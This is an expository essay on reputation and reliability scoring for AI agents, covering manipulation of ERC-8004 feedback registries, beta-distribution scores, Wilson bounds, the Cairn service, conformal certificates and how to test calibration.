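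The flagged percentages are therefore best read as the proportion of raters who share a first funder with other raters. Some of these raters are surely fake, but the number can't be determined from the paper. Its case against the unfiltered average would hold even if every flagged rater were honest, because the mixed scales, the missing evidence and the thousands of rated agents without a registration file would remain.

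### Starting again under a new name

If a provider can replace an agent's identity with a new one, the agent can escape a bad record without fake ratings. Friedman and Resnick call such easily replaced identities "cheap pseudonyms". On ERC-8004, a new identity costs only a transaction fee, and providers can register them in bulk. OB-David classed 20,678 agents on Ethereum as batch registrations, although platforms also register agents in batches for legitimate reasons.

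An agent gains by replacing its identity whenever clients think worse of its record than of no record. Agents with bad records therefore tend to return as newcomers. Suppose 100 honest new agents succeed at 90% of tasks, and 50 failed agents with a success rate of 50% join them under new names. A client who cannot tell them apart can expect an average success rate of (90 + 25)/150, or about 77%. The engineer with the broken login service needs an 80% chance of success to justify a fee of 4, so every newcomer is now a bad choice for her at that fee, including the 100 honest ones that would have met her threshold.

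She would hire a newcomer if the fee were below 3, since a 77% success rate is then enough to make delegation worthwhile. So each honest newcomer has to give up a quarter of its fee until it has a record, only because others can change their names. The client's suspicion of newcomers is reasonable, and it also discourages renaming, since a provider that starts again must work at the lower fee.

A provider can also keep the old identity and open a second record on another blockchain. Feedback on ERC-8004 stays on the blockchain where the rater left it. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but the same agents ranged from 40 to 100 on Base, and the two sets of scores were not significantly correlated. This gap lets a provider advertise whichever score is better, though it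 doesn't prove concealment, because the scales are so inconsistent.

### Selling or stealing a good record

A good record, by contrast, is worth keeping even after the agent that earned it is gone. On ERC-8004, ratings are attached to the agent's number, which belongs to whoever holds the token, so anyone who buys the token also gets the ratings. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a developer of token standards objected that someone might buy a trading agent with a score of 100 and a 200% profit behind it and then lose money, because the same agent can produce different results on another machine or in another market. Clients have at least as much to fear as the buyer, since they may not know that anything has changed.

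Suppose the provider of agent B, which has succeeded in 470 of 500 tasks, sells B's identity to a buyer who runs a much cheaper model behind it, one that succeeds half the time. Even if every outcome is recorded accurately, B's overall success rate stays at or above 0.8 until the buyer has done 234 jobs, about 117 of them failures. At a fee of 4, those jobs bring in 936. If all the clients are like the engineer, they are about 2,100 worse off than if they had done the work themselves.

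Agent A's record of 12 successes in 12 tasks would fall below 0.8 after only nine such jobs. B's long history makes it the safer choice, but it also makes B's identity more valuable to a fraudulent buyer, because many old successes hide new failures for longer.

Even without a sale, an owner can change the registration file at any time, building a record with an expensive model and then putting a cheaper one behind the same number. Someone who obtains the key to the owner's account can also steal the record by transferring the token to themselves. The thief then benefits from the record, while the victim has to start again at a newcomer's fee.

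A transfer is not suspicious in itself, because platforms often register identities in bulk and then pass them to users. Xiong and colleagues describe an account associated with the project Nookplot that received 6,975 agent tokens and sent 6,909 of them to different addresses. A client who refused every agent whose token had been transferred would turn away many honest ones. She needs to know whether the software or the operator changed after the agent earned its ratings, and she can't learn that from the average.

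### Slandering a rival

False ratings can also lower a rival's score. ERC-8004 stops owners and operators from rating their own agents, but not from rating a competitor's. If the lowest possible rating is 0, pulling an agent with n ratings and a mean of m below a threshold t takes more than n(m − t)/t zeros. An agent with 500 ratings that average 94 falls below 90 after 23 zeros, which cost about six cents on Base. Raising an agent with 500 ratings by the same four points, from 86 to 90, took 200 ratings.

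Slander takes fewer fake ratings than self-promotion when an agent averages 90 out of 100, because a zero moves the mean nine times as far as a 100 does. Rating inflation widens the gap. Where nearly all agents have high ratings and clients require an average of at least 98, six zeros disqualify an agent whose 500 ratings average 99.

The benefit of slander is less certain than its cost. A provider that inflates its own score attracts clients directly, but one that slanders a rival shares the rival's lost clients with every other competitor. If ten similar agents compete and the victim's clients spread evenly over the other nine, the slanderer gets a ninth of them. Slander makes the most sense when two agents dominate a narrow kind of work, as when the engineer has only A and B to choose from.

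The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback, so a rival would have had to be accepted as a client before it could leave a false rating. The rule did nothing to stop a provider from inflating its ratings by authorising its own fake clients, and it would have let a provider withhold authorisation from clients that might rate it poorly. In the discussion thread, one group of developers recommended dropping the rule because it inhibited feedback without solving the Sybil problem. The deployed contract doesn't include it. An agent can reply publicly to a false rating, but only the account that left the rating can withdraw it.

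Nobody has yet shown that slander is common on these registries. The flagged ratings on BNB Smart Chain lowered scores, but they were mostly 70s spread over hundreds of agents, whereas a malicious rival would more likely give zeros to a single agent. The 2,946 zeros tagged "trade" on Base look more like slander when averaged with marks out of 100, but the raters probably meant only "no". A client who sees only the average cannot tell an attack on an agent from a misunderstanding about the scale.

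## How to compute a score that states its own uncertainty

If an agent's records are genuine and its outcomes have been checked, an issuer can compute a probability of success, with an interval, from counts alone. The records of agents A and B from the earlier example meet both conditions. A has succeeded in 12 of 12 repairs and B in 470 of 500. The engineer should delegate only if the chance of success is above 0.8.

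### From counts to a probability

The issuer starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate is before any results come in. The usual choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density at a rate p is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). If the tasks are independent, the probability of s successes and f failures is proportional to p^s(1 − p)^f. Bayes' rule tells the issuer to multiply the two, which gives

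p^(a+s−1)(1 − p)^(b+f−1).

This is another beta distribution, Beta(a + s, b + f), so the whole calculation consists of adding the successes to a and the failures to b. The mean of the new distribution,

(a + s)/(a + b + s + f),

is the probability that the agent will succeed at its next task of the same kind. The prior works like a small record of a successes and b failures that every agent starts with. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at the start, and the two agents come out as follows.

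| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 100% | 94% |
| Distribution after the evidence | Beta(13, 1) | Beta(471, 31) |
| Mean | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 95% interval | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Chance that the true rate is below 0.8 | 5.5% | almost zero |

A's raw average is six percentage points higher than B's, but B's mean is one point higher than A's. A still has a 56% chance of being the better agent. B has the higher mean because A could turn out to be much worse than B but only slightly better.

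*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this calculation for online marketplaces, with a uniform prior and clients' feedback as the evidence. A client can split her feedback on a partly satisfactory job, for instance into half a success and half a failure, and feedback on valuable transactions can carry more weight. But the published rating is only the mean, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A seller with 7 good marks and 1 bad one gets 0.6, and so does a seller with 79 good and 19 bad, although there is far more evidence about the second. If the counts are clients' marks instead of checked outcomes, the result estimates only the chance of another good mark.

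### The Wilson lower bound

Some websites rank items by a cautious estimate of the success rate instead of the mean. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommends the lower end of an interval that the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927. For an observed success rate q in n tasks, it is

(q + z²/2n − z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Miller's example is an item with 2 positive ratings out of 2, which a raw average places above an item with 100 out of 101. Their Wilson bounds are 0.34 and 0.95, so the order reverses. For agents A and B the bounds are 0.76 and 0.92, close to the lower ends of their beta intervals.

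The Wilson bound needs no prior, because it is a statement about the method and not about one agent's rate. An issuer that computes it for many agents should find the true rate above the bound about 97.5% of the time. (Miller gives 95%, but that is the figure for the two-sided interval.)

A low bound can mean either a poor agent or a short record, so it is a bad substitute for p in the delegation formula. The engineer would reject A if she compared 0.76 with her threshold, although she can expect to gain by hiring it. Miller's code also gives an item with no ratings a score of 0, which puts every new agent at the bottom of the list. Even an agent that never failed would need 42 tasks to overtake B. In *Bayesian Average Ratings*, Miller (2012) later addressed the problem with a Bayesian method, which he considers much more flexible.

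*Ranking Items With Star Ratings* extends the cautious estimate to star ratings by adding one imaginary rating at each level and subtracting a margin for uncertainty. An item with twelve five-star ratings then scores 3.95. The score now accounts for a small sample, but it is still an average of opinions.

### When the interval changes the decision

For a single repair, the engineer needs only the mean, which gives an expected payoff of 23.9 from A and 24.1 from B. If she dislikes risk, she may require a higher chance of success, but she would still compare the mean with that requirement.

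The interval matters over a long run of tasks. In a hundred repairs, the engineer can expect about seven failures with A and six with B. If more than 20 repairs fail, she would have done better to do all the work herself. The chance of more than 20 failures is about 6% with A and close to zero with B, so a firm that can't tolerate a bad year has good reason to choose B, even if the means were equal.

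A wide interval can also be a reason to try an agent. Suppose the engineer gives A the first ten of her hundred repairs. There is a 57% chance that all ten succeed, in which case A's mean rises to 0.96 and she gives it the other 90. If any fail, she switches to B. On average this plan earns her about 28 more than hiring B every time, although the expected payoff of each trial repair is 0.3 lower with A than with B. If A's mean of 0.93 came from thousands of tasks, ten more results would hardly change it, so the trial would be pointless.

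The interval also shows how much the score depends on the prior. With Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½), another common choice when little is known, A's mean is 0.96 and B's is still 0.94, so A moves into first place. A ranking that depends on the choice of prior is not a sound reason to prefer A. A commenter on *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, a forum post about Miller's method, suggests ranking by the lower end of the interval from Jeffreys' prior, saying it probably handles small samples better than the mean.

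### Priors for new agents

Under the uniform prior, a new agent has a mean of 0.5, so the engineer would never hire one. An issuer can do better by looking at how similar agents turned out. If their true success rates average m with a variance of v, the matching beta prior has

a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1 and a = m(a + b).

With an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.12, this gives roughly Beta(8, 2), as if each newcomer had already attempted ten tasks and failed two. The 95% interval of this prior runs from 0.52 to 0.97. Using it lowers A's mean from 0.93 to 0.91 and hardly changes B's. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a simulation of a labour market for AI agents, uses a community base rate in a similar way.

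This puts good newcomers at a disadvantage, because they start with other agents' failures on their record. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would typically need 20 tasks before its mean reached 0.9. The issuer must also decide which agents count as similar, and every provider wants its agent grouped with the best ones.

### Old evidence and new models

When B's provider replaces the underlying model, B's 500 results describe a version that clients can no longer hire. The new version probably has something in common with the old one, so the issuer could keep a tenth of the evidence, counted as 47 successes and 3 failures, instead of deleting it all. B's distribution would then be Beta(48, 4), with a mean of 0.92 and an interval from 0.84 to 0.98.

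Suppose the new model succeeds only 70% of the time. With the full record, B's mean would stay above 0.8 for almost 700 more tasks. With a tenth of the record, it would fall below 0.8 after about 64. But if the update changed nothing, keeping only a tenth would discard 450 valid results and make the interval more than three times as wide.

Providers don't always announce changes, so many systems discount old evidence continuously. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the existing counts by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, whenever a new mark arrives. With λ = 0.99, even a long record counts as at most 100 tasks. In the earlier example, where B is sold to a buyer who uses a cheaper model, the mean would fall below 0.8 after about 37 jobs instead of more than 200. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, applies a similar decay so that no agent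 keeps its authority permanently.

Forgetting also limits how high a score can get. With λ = 0.9, an endless run of successes counts as only ten, so the mean cannot exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts beta reputation to language-model agents that negotiate with one another, and its scores have the same ceiling. A client who required a 95% chance of success could never hire an agent based on such a score, however reliable the agent was.

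### Separate scores for separate tasks

*TrustFlow* (2026), a proposed reputation system for markets of agents, replaces an agent's single score with a vector, a list of numbers that can record expertise in both medicine and data science. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* keeps a separate beta record for each combination of agent and task type. If B's 500 repairs were spread evenly over ten types, with 47 successes in each, every type would have the distribution Beta(48, 4). The interval for each type would run from 0.84 to 0.98, which is wider than the overall interval of 0.92 to 0.96.

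With more scores, it is also more likely that at least one will be high by chance. Even if B's true rate were 94% for every type, it would have a 37% chance of a perfect 50 out of 50 in at least one of them, and its provider could advertise that result. An issuer can reduce both problems by using B's overall record as the prior for each type, with a weight of perhaps ten tasks. Each type's score then stays near the overall average until there is enough evidence to move it. The risk is that success at common tasks will hide a weakness at rare ones until enough failures accumulate.

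### A narrow interval around a false number

Suppose agent E has succeeded in 6 of 12 real tasks. Under the uniform prior, E's score has a mean of 0.5 and an interval from 0.25 to 0.75, so the engineer should do the work herself. If E's provider then adds 100 fake successes, the distribution becomes Beta(107, 7), with a mean of 0.94 and an interval from 0.89 to 0.97. E now has the same mean as B, to two decimal places, and looks far better documented than A. The 100 fakes would cost 27 cents at the median price Xiong and colleagues found for a rating on the Base blockchain.

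The formula counts each fake as an independent, truthful observation. The interval covers only the chance variation in a sample of real results, so more fakes make it narrower without bringing it closer to the truth. The Wilson bound doesn't correct for this, since it gives E 0.89.

Evidence can be less informative than it looks even when nobody cheats. If all of B's repairs were in one firm's code, an unusually tidy codebase could have made all of them easier. If the outcomes of any two tasks had a correlation of 0.05, 500 tasks would give a client at another firm only as much information as about 19 independent ones, since 500/(1 + 499 × 0.05) ≈ 19. An issuer that ignored this correlation would publish an interval several times too narrow.

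Jøsang and Ismail assume that reports are independent, that the same report never counts twice, and that nobody can change identity. Their system can also discount a mark according to the rater's reputation. A good mark from a rater with three good marks of its own and no bad ones then counts as half a success. A mark from a rater with no record counts for nothing, so a hundred new accounts would add nothing to E's score.

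But the accounts can first build reputations by praising one another, as in a Sybil attack. Jøsang and Ismail describe an attempt to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, in which two of the three sellers had earned good ratings partly from each other and partly from honest sales. Honest sales also don't prove that a seller rates others honestly.

Limiting the influence of very active raters helps somewhat. In the simulated market of *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets* (2025), a beta score reduced rating inflation by suppressing very early reviews and overactive reviewers. But prices tracked data quality less closely than in the same market without a reputation system.

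### Cairn, a shared memory for agents

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a working service that lets an agent look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Each rating has a score from 0 to 1, based on written descriptions of each level, and a weight for the strength of the evidence. Cairn uses the ratings to update a beta distribution that starts at Beta(1, 1), and the evidence loses half its weight every three days.

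If n is the weight of the evidence that remains and μ is the mean of the distribution, Cairn computes

c = n/(n + 3) and composite score = cμ + (1 − c)/2.

Cairn measures confidence as c. When c is low, the composite stays near 0.5, so a single worst-possible rating lowers a new agent's composite only to 0.46. If all 12 of A's successes were recorded today, its composite would be 0.84, with a confidence of 0.8. After three days without new ratings, the composite would fall to 0.75. Even if all 500 of B's results were recorded today, its composite would fall to 0.51 after 30 days without work.

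The figure of 0.8 is 12/(12 + 3), not the probability of any event. A client who wants an interval has to calculate it from the underlying evidence. By the same formula, ten fake ratings of 1.0 would give an unknown agent a composite of 0.82 and a confidence of 0.77.

Chard and colleagues tested the scorer in a simulation in which agents chose peers, received a right or wrong answer and then left a rating. Faulty agents answered correctly with a fixed probability, and their final scores differed from their true accuracy by an average of 0.017. Chard and colleagues conclude that the composite estimates how often an agent succeeds, rather than only ranking agents. The result supports this only under favourable conditions, because both the honest and the faulty agents in this comparison rated truthfully.

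It also requires a steady flow of ratings. Under Cairn's normal settings, an agent that succeeds 94% of the time and receives five ratings a day would settle at a composite of about 0.85, because old ratings count for less over time and the formula pulls the score towards 0.5. The composite also estimates a success rate only if raters give 1 for success and 0 for failure, as they did in the simulation. Cairn's live ratings can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

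In another test, some agents rated all their peers 0. While these agents were in the minority, the system almost never misclassified an honest agent as bad, but as they approached half of all raters, it misclassified nearly every honest agent. The failure is sudden because Cairn's trust filter uses a cut-off of 0.5. If a share x of a flawless agent's ratings are false zeros, its score settles near 1 − x, which falls below 0.5 when x rises above 0.5.

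The probability becomes wrong much sooner. If 10% of the ratings are false zeros, a flawless agent's score is about 0.9, and if slightly more than 20% are, it falls below the engineer's threshold of 0.8. Slanderers can therefore drive away a good agent's clients without being a majority, unless the cut-off is as low as 0.5.

The way clients used the scores also affected the evidence. When agents picked peers at random, the scorer identified liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (F1 accounts for both missed liars and false alarms). When agents hired only peers that passed the trust filter, the F1 score fell to 0.07. The filter stopped work from reaching suspicious agents, so nobody collected the ratings that would have exposed them. An issuer whose clients follow its advice may need to pay for tests of some agents that nobody hires.

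### A certificate from randomly chosen tasks

An issuer can avoid submitted ratings altogether by drawing tasks at random and checking the results itself. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes a certificate based on this idea. The issuer puts each question to the system several times, typically ten, and groups answers that mean the same thing. A person then checks whether the most frequent answer is right. If it is right for s of n questions, the system's reliability level is

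s/(n + 1).

With 94 correct answers out of 100, the level is 0.931, the same as the beta mean with a uniform prior, (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the 12 and 500 repairs had been random samples and each had produced only one answer, A would get 0.92 and B 0.94, in the same order as their beta means.

The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that gives a set of answers instead of one and guarantees how often the set contains a correct answer. The guarantee needs no prior and holds whatever kinds of mistakes the system makes. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the accuracy of the most frequent answer to a new question will be at least the reliability level. The average gap between that accuracy and the level is at most 1/(n + 1), or about one percentage point for 100 questions.

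A lucky sample can put the certified level above the true success rate, so a client with a single certificate should not treat the level as a lower bound, although Mouzouni calls it one. With 94 correct answers out of 100, the beta interval under a uniform prior runs from 0.88 to 0.97, so a client who needs 0.92 has much less assurance than a certified level of 0.931 suggests. The guarantee also applies to the average across questions, so the success rate on difficult ones may be far lower.

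All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the checked questions and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. Random draws from the same pool of tasks satisfy it. Mouzouni lists several ways to break it, such as choosing test questions by hand, updating the system after the check, or letting an adversary pick the new questions. A system may also have seen a public benchmark's questions in training, in which case the level would not carry over to a client's own work. He therefore recommends checking 50 to 100 tasks from the client's own field and repeating the check after each update.

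In Mouzouni's experiments, GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored 94.6% on grade-school mathematics, 83.4% on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects and 69.9% on short programming problems. When he instead asked for sets of answers that would contain a correct one 90% of the time, the sets missed that target on three of the five benchmarks. On the programming problems, they contained a correct answer only 70.7% of the time. For about 27% of those problems, GPT-4.1 never produced a correct program in 20 attempts, so no set of its answers could have included one.

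The experiments cover single questions and answers, whereas agents carry out tasks with many steps. The certificate also applies to the most frequent of ten answers, so a client who pays for a single attempt gets less than the certified reliability. On the mathematics questions, the error rate was 4.6% with ten attempts and 6.4% with one. For a code repair, the client would need a way to group ten different patches. Mouzouni grouped programs by whether they passed the tests, which a client can do only if she already has good tests. An agent can attempt tasks such as sending emails or making purchases ten times only in a simulated environment, and success there is weaker evidence about the real one.

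## What calibration means and how it is tested

To test an issuer's scores, a tester takes all the tasks that received a particular score and counts how many succeeded. The test is the same whether the scores come from a beta distribution, a random sample of tasks or an expert's guess.

### The definition

Let S be the score that an issuer gives a task, and let Y be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The scores are calibrated if

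P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

for every value s that the issuer uses, so that 80% of the tasks scored 0.8 succeed. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, applies the same definition to weather forecasters. Nobody needs to know the "true" probability of rain on a single day, and Dawid doubts that the idea has much practical meaning. The test needs only the forecasts and a record of the days on which it rained.

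Many issuers give each agent one score for a whole class of tasks. A tester can then pool agents with the same score and check, for example, whether 80% of all tasks done by agents scored 0.8 succeed. But in a pooled test, one agent's overstated score can cancel out another's understated one.

### What to settle before the test

The issuer first has to define success in a way that someone can check. In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents' measured calibration was noticeably better on those 26 than on the full set. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

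The definition of success should also state whether the score refers to one attempt or to the agent's average over many attempts at the same task. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the average from 100 attempts per question, enough to measure each question's success rate to within about ten percentage points. Few clients could pay for 100 attempts at a code repair, so most tests of agents have to use one attempt per task and pool the results from many tasks.

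A score applies to a population of tasks and a period of time. A repair that passes its tests on Monday may break the login service on Friday, so the issuer needs to set a deadline, such as 30 days after delivery, and count any fault that appears by then as a failure. The calibration test should exclude tasks that haven't reached the deadline, or some will count as successes only because their faults haven't appeared yet.

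Every task needs a recorded outcome, including those that fail. Suppose an issuer gives each of 100 tasks a score of 0.8, and 76 succeed, 14 fail and 10 crash without leaving a result. If the issuer drops the crashes, the success rate is 76 out of 90, or 84%, and the score looks too low. If it counts the crashes as failures, the rate is 76%, and the score was too high. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large language models on command-line tasks, counts every attempt that ends in an error as a failure.

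Finally, the issuer must fix each score before anyone knows the outcome. In *Blind Spots*, the models saw only the task's instructions and estimated their chance of success five times, and the researchers used the mean. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for their confidence after they had finished the work. A tester can check either kind of forecast for calibration, but only a forecast made before the work starts can help a client decide whether to delegate it.

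The choice of test cases must not depend on the outcomes either. Dawid lets the tester select cases by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome. If the rule could also use the outcome, a tester could pick only the days without rain and make any forecaster look wrong. Similarly, an issuer could leave out failed tasks to make its scores look good.

### Calibrated but useless, miscalibrated but useful

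Suppose half of a firm's repairs are routine and half are hard, and an agent succeeds at 90% of the routine ones and 50% of the hard ones. An issuer that scores every repair at 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of all repairs succeed. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain. Another issuer scores routine repairs at 0.95 and hard ones at 0.6, and both scores are too high.

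A reliability diagram plots the observed success frequency against the score. The points for calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. The flat score has one point on the diagonal, at (0.7, 0.7). The split score has two points below it, at (0.95, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.5).

The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as the average of |P(Y = 1 | s) − s| over all the scores given, which is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal. The error is 0 for the flat score and ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.075 for the split score.

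The Brier score, the mean squared difference between scores and outcomes, ranks the flat and split scores in the opposite order. Lower is better. With a flat score of 0.7, each success adds 0.3² = 0.09 and each failure adds 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The split score averages about 0.176.

Murphy's decomposition from 1973 explains why the order changes:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

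Reliability is the average squared distance between each score and the success frequency at that score, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between those frequencies and the overall success rate, so it measures how well the scores separate easy tasks from hard ones. Uncertainty is m(1 − m), where m is the overall success rate, so it depends only on the tasks and the agent.

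Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that reliability and resolution are differences between Brier scores. If the issuer corrected the split score to 0.9 and 0.5, its Brier score would be 0.17. Reliability is therefore 0.17625 − 0.17 = 0.00625, the amount that overstating adds to the Brier score. Always giving the overall rate yields 0.21, so resolution is 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04, the amount that distinguishing the two kinds of repair takes off it. Both terms are zero for the flat score.

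The engineer from the earlier sections, who can do a repair herself for a payoff of 20, should delegate only when the score is above 0.8. She never delegates with the flat score, but with the split score she delegates the routine repairs, for an average payoff of 23 each, and does the hard ones herself. The table adds a third, cautious score.

| | Flat | Split | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for routine repairs | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
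| Score for hard repairs | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17625 | 0.17605 |
| Repairs she delegates | none | routine | none |
| Her average payoff | 20 | 21.5 | 20 |

The cautious score has a lower calibration error than the split score and a slightly lower Brier score, but it is useless to a client whose threshold is 0.8. She loses money only when an error moves a score across that threshold, whereas the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 1. An issuer whose clients have similar thresholds should therefore also report how often tasks scored just above and just below that level succeed.

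If the engineer keeps records, she will eventually notice that repairs scored 0.79 succeed 90% of the time, and she can start treating 0.79 as 0.9. This correction is called recalibration. It can't help with the flat score, because that score gives every repair the same number.

The flat score is also calibrated only for this mix of tasks. If four fifths of next month's repairs are routine, 82% will succeed, and the flat score will be off by 0.12 even though the agent hasn't changed. Separate scores of 0.9 for routine repairs and 0.5 for hard ones would still be calibrated.

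Rabanser and colleagues separately measure discrimination with AUROC, the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. If ties count as half, AUROC is 0.5 for the flat score, the same as for random guessing, and 0.74 for both the split and the cautious score. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibration that keeps the order doesn't change it.

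Brier scores from different pools of tasks are hard to compare. Agent B succeeds at 94% of its repairs, so an issuer that gave each repair a score of 0.94 would have a Brier score of 0.056, far better than the split score's 0.176, without distinguishing between any two repairs. It is fairer to compare an issuer's forecasts with an easily available alternative forecast for the same tasks. Siegert warns that the overall average is often too weak a benchmark when results follow a trend. If an agent has improved with each new model, its success rate over the last month would be a stronger one.

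### Bins and small samples

If every task has a different score, there is only one outcome per score, and each observed frequency is 0 or 1. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that Murphy's decomposition then becomes trivial, since reliability equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty. Testers usually avoid this by grouping similar scores into bins. For N tasks, of which n_b fall into bin b, the estimated calibration error is

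Σ (n_b/N) × |success frequency in b − mean score in b|.

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half the repairs are routine and succeed 90% of the time, and the other half are hard and succeed 50% of the time. If an issuer scores the routine repairs 0.5 and the hard ones 0.9, the true calibration error is 0.4. But in a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the mean score and the success frequency are both 0.7, so the estimated error is zero.

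Binning also distorts the decomposition. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) shows that when scores vary within a bin, Murphy's three terms no longer add up to the Brier score and two more are needed. In the paper's example of 4,928 sea temperature forecasts, the three terms combined exceeded the actual Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins. Reliability and resolution both rose with the number of bins, so two issuers can't compare these figures unless they use the same bins.

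With narrow bins, chance becomes the main problem. Suppose an issuer's scores are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and a tester sorts 100 tasks into ten bins of ten. A bin with a true success rate of about 72% will often contain six or nine successes. Since the formula uses absolute differences, these deviations add up instead of cancelling out, and the estimated calibration error averages about 0.10 even though the true error is zero. This average falls to about 0.03 with 1,000 tasks and 0.01 with 10,000. A perfectly calibrated issuer tested on 100 tasks will therefore usually look worse than the split score, whose true error is 0.075.

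In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found the same effect when they simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with 200 images and 15 equal-width bins. Estimates can also be too low, but the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The bias also led to bad choices of recalibration method. Across ten image classifiers, choosing by the usual estimate gave the best of three methods three times, and choosing by a less biased estimate gave it seven times.

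To fix this, they recommend putting equal numbers of cases in each bin and using as many bins as possible while success frequencies still rise from one bin to the next. They also recommend an older estimator that subtracts the expected bias. The best number of bins grows with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives this number from upper bounds on the bias.

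A tester can also measure calibration without bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses isotonic regression, which finds the curve that best fits the outcomes without ever falling as the score rises. Its diagram includes a band showing how far a calibrated score could stray from the diagonal by chance. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction on some of the data and measures how much it helps on the rest. A poor correction can only lower this estimate of calibration error, so errors in the estimate tend to make an issuer look better calibrated than it is, whereas noise in the ordinary estimate makes it look worse.

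To check one score level, a tester can use the usual margin of error, 1.96√(s(1 − s)/n). For tasks scored 0.8, a margin of ten percentage points requires about 60 outcomes, five points about 250, and two points about 1,500. The engineer whose repair was worth 300 had a threshold of 0.98. To check a score of 0.98 to within one point, she would need about 750 outcomes at that level alone.

These numbers assume independent outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 26 τ-bench tasks five times, but those 130 runs contain much less information than runs of 130 different tasks. The problem is worse in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which records an agent's confidence at every step of a task, because all the steps share one outcome. For its live results, the paper therefore uses a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole tasks with replacement, recalculates the measure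 each time and reports the spread. The paper warns that its other intervals, which resample individual steps, understate the uncertainty.

### Errors that cancel out between groups

An issuer's scores can be calibrated on average but wrong for every client. For example, it might score all repairs at 0.8 when success rates depend on both the type of repair and the size of the client's firm, with equal numbers of tasks in each of the four combinations.

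| | Large firms | Small firms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web services | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Databases | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The score is calibrated overall, for each type of repair, and for each size of firm. But if a small firm only needs its web service repaired, 70% of the repairs will succeed, and at the engineer's prices the firm would lose 3 on each repair it delegated.

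Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that rules out this kind of error. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define it for a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. For a small tolerance α, the scores must roughly satisfy

|P(Y = 1 | S = s, task in G) − s| ≤ α

for every group G in the collection and every score s. If the collection includes small firms' web repairs, the score of 0.8 fails. The paper's own example is a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repayment. The lender is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but it turns away the members who would repay.

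Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the collection of groups to those that someone could have identified efficiently from the available data. Requiring calibration for every conceivable group would be unreasonable because it would amount to requiring perfect predictions. An auditor who looks at the outcomes can always find some group that did better than its scores, but that group may just have been lucky.

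Multicalibration needn't make scores less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to turn any set of scores into a multicalibrated one with an equal or lower average squared error. The main difficulty is getting enough data. Their first, rough bound on the number of outcomes needed to learn such scores is proportional to log(number of groups)/(α⁶γ⁶), where α is the allowed calibration error and γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Doubling the number of groups hardly changes the bound, but halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 64. They later tighten this bound. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) finds that full multicalibration is infeasible in practice when there are more than a few possible outcomes, rather than just success and failure.

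Testing also requires a lot of data. Ten types of task, five kinds of client and four score levels make 200 combinations, and checking each one to within five percentage points at a success rate of 80% takes about 49,000 outcomes in total. Even if every score were right, about ten of the 200 combinations would fail a test at the 5% level by chance. An issuer should therefore name the groups that matter to its clients in advance and publish the number of outcomes behind each.

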